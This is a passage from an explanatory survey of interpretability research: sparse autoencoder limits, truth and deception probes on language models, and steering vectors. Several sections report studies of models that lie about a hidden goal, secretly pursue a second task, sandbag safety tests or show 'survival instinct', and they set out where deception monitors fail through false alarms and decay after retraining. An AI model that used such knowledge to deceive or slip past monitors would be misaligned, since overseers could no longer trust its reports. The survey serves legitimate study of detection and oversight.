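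The main novelty over earlier work was where researchers applied the method and how far they scaled it. SPINE had already combined a sparse autoencoder with an overcomplete dictionary, and it traces sparse autoencoders back to lecture notes from 2011. ACE and CRAFT had extracted concept directions from a network's activations without labels. But neither line of work had produced a dictionary of millions of directions that covers whatever a commercial language model might read. CRAFT's dictionaries describe one class at a time, and the concepts in pictures of chainsaws are easier to anticipate than those in general text.

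### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the example with three features, suppose features 1 and 2 are present. An SAE that measures each feature with a dot product gets 0.5 for both. Its reconstruction, the sum of half of each direction, is (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87). The squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the original vector's squared length.

Errors in real SAEs are of a similar size. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. The unexplained part may include patterns that the model's answers depend on, because leaving out a rare or faint pattern adds little to the squared error. Someone who searches the features for signs of deception and finds none therefore can't rule out that the signs were in the unexplained part.

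### More than one dictionary fits

CRAFT notes that its factorisation is generally not unique. In the example of the shirt, lawn and zebra, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) perfectly reconstruct the activations of all three pictures with non-negative codes, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose codes are the activations themselves.

The first dictionary gives a sparser solution, with four codes above zero compared with six for the other. But if the dictionary can have three entries, the sparsest solution gives each picture its own direction and needs only three codes above zero. "Zebra on grass" then becomes a separate concept, and the directions for stripes and grass are both inactive on a picture that shows both. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend partly on how many entries its maker allows.

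The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a way to make dictionaries for large vision models more stable.

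These results are a problem for the idea that an SAE lists *the* features of a model. They matter less for any single feature, since a direction may be real and useful even if another run missed it, and researchers can test a worrying feature by changing the activations along its direction. But because the list changes with the SAE's starting values, researchers can't rely on it to count the concepts in a layer or to show that one is absent.

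### Simple probes and the case for discovery

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that did not appear in the training data. Linear probes on the activations did better than classifiers that used SAE features, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools. SAEs also did worse than simpler methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models.

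The result makes sense because an SAE computes its codes from the activations. The codes can't contain any information about harmful intent that the activations lack, and they may lose some in the reconstruction. A probe can also use any direction in the layer, while a classifier that uses a few SAE features is limited to directions chosen to reconstruct activations on text in general. When labelled examples of a concept are available, there is little reason to expect an SAE to outperform a probe.

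Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, but argue that critics had tested SAEs on the wrong task. Detecting harmful requests means acting on a concept people already have. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, where a probe can't be used because it needs labels. The basketball jerseys found with ACE are an early example. TCAV can test that concept and a probe can detect it once someone has noticed it, but people first noticed it by using ACE.

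This defence is persuasive, but it gives SAEs a smaller role. If an SAE is used only to suggest hypotheses, it can be incomplete and unstable and still be worth running, provided that somebody checks each hypothesis by other means. But used this way, it can't certify that a model is free of some hidden tendency, which was one of the more ambitious hopes for the method.

By 2026, some researchers were trying to do without a fixed dictionary. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a written description in place of an SAE's codes, so nobody has to name millions of features one by one. In explainable AI, Kůr and colleagues returned to a problem Yeh and colleagues had raised and looked for guarantees that a set of concepts is complete.

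## Probes for truth and deception in language models

In Google DeepMind's tests, linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. Since 2022, alignment researchers have also tried the harder task of using probes to judge from a language model's activations whether what it writes is true and whether it is lying. By then, language researchers had found several ways a probe can score well and still mislead.

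### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can learn a task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this with ELMo, a language model that produces an activation vector for each word of a sentence. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. A word's vector depends on its context, but a probe can still identify the word from it fairly easily. A probe could therefore recognise "dog" and repeat the label that "dog" had in training, even if ELMo's activations contained no information about nouns.

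To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred:

| | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control task | verb | adverb | noun | verb | preposition |

Grammar is no help with the control task, so the probe has to memorise each word separately. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

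| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe with 1,000 hidden units beat a linear probe by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging but by 21.6 points on random labels. Its tagging accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably widen the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels.

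Selectivity also affects how to interpret a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4), so the first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognise in it. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

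Kim and colleagues had already trained CAVs on random pictures as a control for TCAV, though Hewitt and Liang do not cite the TCAV paper. Random pictures and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks both use meaningless labels, but they guard against different mistakes. Random pictures show whether a concept's direction affects the class score differently from an arbitrary direction. Control tasks show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. TCAV needs a control for memorisation less because its test pictures are new. In language, test sentences reuse words from the training sentences, so good accuracy on new sentences does not rule out memorisation.

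Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, so the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but another test suggested the opposite. Control tasks rely on the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels, which may be false if the activations clearly identify words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative measure that doesn't require tuning the probe.

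### Removing a property and watching the output

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is present in the activations. To test whether a model uses the property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed it and observed how the model's predictions changed, a method they called *Amnesic Probing*.

They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation vector *h*, and then removed the classifier's direction *w*, scaled to length 1:

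*h*′ = *h* − (*w·h*)*w*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 4), and nothing remains along *w*. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what was left. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
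|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can find where phrases start much more accurately than chance, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance, though six is a small sample.

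The result for grammatical relations is less convincing than Elazar and colleagues suggest. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly all the information in them, and the random control did almost as much damage. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both cut accuracy to 4.7%. With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries did slight harm, so a property's importance depends on the task.

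### Truth without labels

To train a truth probe in the ordinary way, someone has to label statements as true or false. People cannot do this for questions they can't answer, and a probe trained on their labels might learn what people believe instead of what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which needs questions but no answers:

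1. Turn each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be false.
2. Record the model's activation vector at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the clearest difference within each pair would be the word "Yes" or "No" itself.
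4. Train a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability *p* that the text is true.

If *x*⁺ is the text with "Yes" and *x*⁻ the text with "No", training minimises the average of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, confidence, penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For the question about cats, some possible outputs give these losses:

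| *p* for "Yes" | *p* for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). In the third row this gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of questions about topics such as reviews, stories and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The average excludes a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of the models' own answers did.

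The most interesting test for alignment research began prompts with wrongly answered questions to lead models into further mistakes. These prompts reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe can therefore recover right answers when the model's output is wrong. But this result comes from a single model, because most of the others were not misled.

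CCS also isn't entirely free of labels. The loss stays the same if the probe's probabilities for true and false texts are swapped, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, although they also describe how the choice could in principle be made without labels.

### Any feature that flips will do

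In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the loss. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so.

Let *h* be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, chosen on any basis. A probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has a perfect loss, and its answers reproduce *h*. The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the confidence term is 0 because one of the probabilities is always 0.

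Suppose someone adds the word "banana" to half the questions and "shed" to the rest. Unit A in a toy layer is 1 on true texts and −1 on false ones. Unit B is 1 on texts that pair "banana" with "Yes" or "shed" with "No", and −1 otherwise.

| Question | Added word | A on "Yes" | A on "No" | B on "Yes" | B on "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | banana | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
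| Is ice frozen water? | shed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Is the sun cold? | shed | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Every column averages zero, so normalisation changes nothing. A probe that reads unit A with a weight of 3 outputs 0.95 for one text in each pair and 0.05 for the other, which gives a loss of about 0.002. A probe that reads unit B has the same loss, but it detects the added word and gets half the questions wrong.

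The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training would find them, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" to the reviews at random and trained 50 CCS probes from different starting values. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods, k-means and principal component analysis, also identified the word.

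In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. When the prompt described her views only in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the questions those views applied to. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result.

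CCS's results mostly matched those of principal component analysis, which does not use the consistency loss. The results seem to depend mainly on the contrast pairs, and CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in those pairs. Kim and colleagues had similarly warned that a linear classifier will return a direction for any set of pictures.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They average the two activation vectors of each pair, which cancels features that flip between the two texts, such as A and B, but keeps features the texts share, such as the added word. They then group similar averages into clusters and normalise each cluster separately.

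In the toy example, this gives a "banana" cluster and a "shed" cluster. Within the "banana" cluster, unit B is 1 on every "Yes" text, so subtracting the average makes it 0. Unit A still averages zero there, so the subtraction doesn't change it, and truth is the only feature left for the probe to find.

In Mistral-7B, a smaller language model, the accuracy of CCS rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on film reviews with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 on those with Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85 respectively, so the activations already contained the right answer. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the experiment with Alice's implied views.

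Clustering does not help when the most prominent feature is someone else's knowledge. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a character.

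### Models trained to be wrong

To test whether a probe follows the truth when the output doesn't, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers even though it has the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

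The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on contrast pairs | 75% |
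| Difference of means | 69% |
| Linear classifier | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The last row is the most damaging for CCS, because unsupervised methods are meant to be trainable on questions nobody can label. The other results are encouraging, because a probe trained only where the model is truthful can still find the right answer where it isn't. These models may have made this easier, though, since they still needed to compute correct answers for Alice's questions. A model that has learned to deceive may not represent the truth in the same way.

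### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

A model can say something false by mistake, so a lie detector needs more than a truth probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a deception probe that later studies have used as a baseline, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A language model receives an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual statement in either case. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Its input leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so a sentence about blue whales ends at "The blue whale is the". This keeps the probe from relying on whether the finished sentence is true.

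The probe transferred surprisingly well to situations unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. But the probe sometimes flagged honest responses as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tried it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.69. It reached 0.98 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, but only 0.37 on a test that pressures models to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly. On that test, it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

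They then trained 2,000 variants to find out what affects performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the factual statements. The best single wording raised the average only to 0.72. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.80, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the wordings after seeing the results.

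A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, not only the difference people had in mind, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with two collections of dog pictures.

### What the probes had learned instead

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for those other differences in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested whether eight earlier probes could pick out the false answers.

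Most probes could separate the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so just by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe has to judge "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one.

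These are some of the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | False answer likelier | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
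| The researchers' own probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer as the more honest one. It had largely learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, which probably correlated with honesty in its training data.

The researchers' own probe is also linear. They fixed the problem by adding training examples in which an instruction demands the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar result. Truth probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored close to zero on deceptive cases, while probes trained on a mixture reached 1.00.

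As von Klinski and colleagues say, the perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed the training data around those tests. The improvement on the character prompts is better evidence, but there are probably other shortcuts. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed the special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

Some of the failures also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even if the statement is a flat-earther's line in a role-play that the user asked for. They chose this definition because a false claim can harm users whatever the reason for it. A probe that treats role-play as honest fails their test, but it may be a reasonable detector of intentional deception.

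### False alarms

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the thresholds a monitor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of ordinary turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

Lies are presumably rare in normal use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive and that the same rates apply to single responses. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe catches about 57 lies and flags about 2,000 honest responses, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate halves the false alarms to about 1,000 but catches only 19 lies, so under 2% of its alarms are correct.

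The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of their actions. The probe therefore had no access to information that was in the deceiving model's activations but not in the transcript. Access to that information is the main reason for using activations instead of text.

### Probes as monitors

Developers are interested in probes partly because they need little extra computing. A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas having another language model review every response takes much more computing. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) refers to production systems that use probes. Published work on these systems covers practical matters such as how to handle very long conversations, combine several layers and compute scores while the model is still writing.

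Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to know whether more varied data would make deception probes competitive with monitors that read text. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They balanced the two halves for length and number of messages so a probe couldn't use these to tell them apart.

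After each action by an agent, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. This method uses contrast pairs, as Burns and colleagues did, but with a probe trained on labels.

In tests where an agent secretly pursued a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions. On another set of tests, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probe had an advantage, because the monitors could not see the agents' instructions to pursue the second task, while the activations may well have reflected them. But recognising the instructions alone would not have been enough, because the probe had to distinguish an agent's secret actions from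 its earlier, innocent ones.

A more demanding test used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so only that model was lying, and no monitor could tell the two apart from the text because their words were the same. The probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the larger dataset or the more powerful probe seems to have made a difference. The probe may partly respond to how familiar the goal is to the model, which would be useful for an audit but would not be lie detection.

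Further training of the model can also make a probe less accurate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which the average AUROC outside the probe's own domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not involve the probe. A developer would therefore need to retest a probe after every update.

### Which earlier controls came back

Burns and colleagues did not include a probe with random weights among their main comparisons. According to Mallen and colleagues, another researcher later tried this and found that some random probes scored well once someone had chosen which end of the probe's output meant "true". Mallen's and Farquhar's teams then both used random probes as a baseline. Kim and colleagues had used random directions for much the same purpose in TCAV five years earlier.

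Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a standard baseline, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning, trained control probes on shuffled labels. In deception research, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang. Von Klinski and colleagues did not use control tasks in their main experiments. The omission is fairly minor because they tested linear probes on material very different from the training data, where memorised examples would help little. Control tasks matter more for powerful probes, such as Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe, a small transformer.

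Von Klinski and colleagues also did not remove the directions their probes had found to see whether the models' answers changed. A monitor doesn't need this test, because it only has to identify deceptive responses. But to show that a model uses a direction to decide whether to lie, researchers would need to remove the direction or add it, as Inference-Time Intervention does with directions for truth.

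The fault that researchers most clearly rediscovered is that probes learn whatever differs between their examples besides the intended concept. Critics of TCAV had shown this for image classifiers by 2022, and in 2019 Goyal and colleagues had measured how badly a correlated colour could distort the result. In their related-work sections, Natarajan and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues discuss other studies of language models but not TCAV or its critics. Von Klinski and colleagues nevertheless arrived at the remedy that suits Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars, which is to include examples where the concept and the shortcut predict opposite labels.

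## Steering vectors and representation engineering

Researchers can test whether a language model uses a property by removing the property's direction from the activations, as Elazar and colleagues did with parts of speech, or by adding more of that direction and seeing what the model writes. A direction added this way is called a *steering vector*. Alignment researchers started using steering vectors in 2023, both to test their interpretations and to change how models behave.

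### From a slope to a push

Let *h* be an activation vector, *v* a concept direction, and *g* the score that the later layers compute from *h*. TCAV uses the sensitivity *S*, the rate at which the score begins to change as the activations move along *v*. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the researcher picks the strength α. When α is small,

*g*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *g*(*h*) + α*S*

If *S* is 2, a step of 0.1 raises the score by about 0.2. If the later layers were linear, this would hold for a step of any size, and TCAV could predict exactly what steering does. In real networks the score follows a curve. Suppose that a step of strength α changes the score by 2α − α²/2:

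| Strength α | Change predicted from *S* | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | −6 |

The prediction fails because *S* changes during the step. After a step of strength α, *S* is 2 − α, which is negative once α exceeds 2. The total effect of steering is the integral of *S* over the whole path, while TCAV uses only the value of *S* at the start. An input can therefore count in favour of a concept in TCAV even though a large step in the same direction lowers the score.

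In a language model, changing the steering strength can change the kind of effect as well as its size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined sparse autoencoder (SAE) features labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated them most. Steering these features produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B, both small models. A label based on a feature's ordinary activations may not describe the feature's effect when it is steered to a different strength.

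### Smile vectors

Computer vision researchers had been adding concept directions to networks since at least 2015. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. They averaged the lists that produced three pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions, and added the average for men with neutral expressions. The generator turned the result into pictures of smiling men. This method applied the word arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues to faces. Using one picture of each kind instead of three gave unstable results.

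Upchurch and colleagues (2017) came even closer to steering in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*. To make a face in a photograph look older, they subtracted a classifier's mean activations on younger faces from its mean activations on older faces. They added a multiple of the resulting vector to the photograph's activations, then searched for an image that would produce the new activations.

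These *attribute vectors* already have the main parts of a steering vector, namely a difference between examples and an adjustable strength. However, Radford and colleagues changed the generator's input, and Upchurch and colleagues reconstructed an image from the altered features. A steering vector changes activations inside the network, which then continues its computation from them.

### One pair of prompts

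The simplest method for language models, *activation addition*, needs only two short prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, applied it to the residual stream, the running total that a transformer keeps for each token and to which every layer adds its output:

1. Run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
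2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations.
3. Multiply the difference by a chosen strength.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the vector at a chosen position in the text, and let the remaining layers continue.

Without steering, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but adding the vector made it write a declaration of love instead. In GPT-2 XL, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of the steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

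The gains were smaller on the more practical task of reducing toxicity. Steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an older model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency.

A single pair also gives a noisy vector, because the vector includes every difference between the two prompts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in how often they occur and which words usually follow them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, report that activation addition does not work consistently across behaviours and depends on the choice of prompts.

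### Pushing attention heads towards the truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, state fewer falsehoods. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. Probes trained on the model's activations correctly classified answers as true or false about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers. The researchers wanted to close this gap by moving the activations towards the side that the probes classified as true.

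They did this in the *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained a separate probe on each head, using questions paired with true or false answers. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, and added to each

α*σθ*

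where *θ* is the truth direction and *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The best values of α were around 15 to 20, so each head moved by 15 to 20 standard deviations. That is far outside its normal range, and far beyond the small steps for which *S* is a good guide.

Li and colleagues compared several choices of *θ*, with the best strength for each. The score combines how truthful the answers are with how informative they are, so a model can't do well by always declining to answer:

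| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random direction | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

The probe weights, which are equivalent to a CAV, helped much less than the difference of means. This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' finding that, in image classifiers, correlated noise turns a probe's weight vector away from the concept. CCS, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, barely beat a random direction, even though Li and colleagues had used labels to decide which end of its direction meant "true".

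The most widely quoted result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where steering raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. In the paper's abstract, this is labelled truthfulness, but truthfulness alone rose similarly, from 32.7% to 66.6%. The gains carried over to other question sets but were smaller. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, LLaMA-7B improved from 35.7% to 40.2%.

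Other results are less favourable. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for the two combined. In the same test, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Steering therefore changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked the answer choices. Some of the gain may come from a more cautious style, since strong steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often.

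### Averaging over many pairs

Panickssery and colleagues kept the simplicity of activation addition but replaced the single pair with hundreds. Their method, *contrastive activation addition*, uses multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers run the model on the question followed by "A" and on the same question followed by "B", subtract the activations at the letter, and average over all questions:

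*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

where *a*ᵢ⁺ is the activation vector for the answer that shows the behaviour in question *i*, and *a*ᵢ⁻ the one for its opposite.

The two texts differ only in a single letter, but that letter could contaminate the vector. Let *d* be the difference due to the behaviour and *e* the difference due to writing "A" instead of "B". A question gives *d* + *e* if "A" shows the behaviour, and *d* − *e* if "B" does. If "A" shows it in a share *p* of the questions, the average is *d* + (2*p* − 1)*e*. The letter term cancels when *p* = 0.5, but when *p* = 0.9 the vector includes 0.8*e*. Orientation contaminated the colour vector in the same way in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with red and green bars.

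The team tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. The next table gives results for five of them in the 13-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the average, over 50 new questions, of the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. "Prompt" means a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
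|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Steering clearly changed most of the behaviours, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy on these questions. The vector had more effect than the prompt on four of the seven behaviours and less on the other three. Using the vector together with the prompt strengthened five of the seven. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have done more.

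They also found that a vector from layer 13 still worked when they added it at other layers, until its effect dropped sharply around layer 17. A direction can survive several layers more or less intact because each transformer layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. This is consistent with the proof by Nicolson and colleagues, which shows only that a concept vector generally has no exact equivalent in a later layer.

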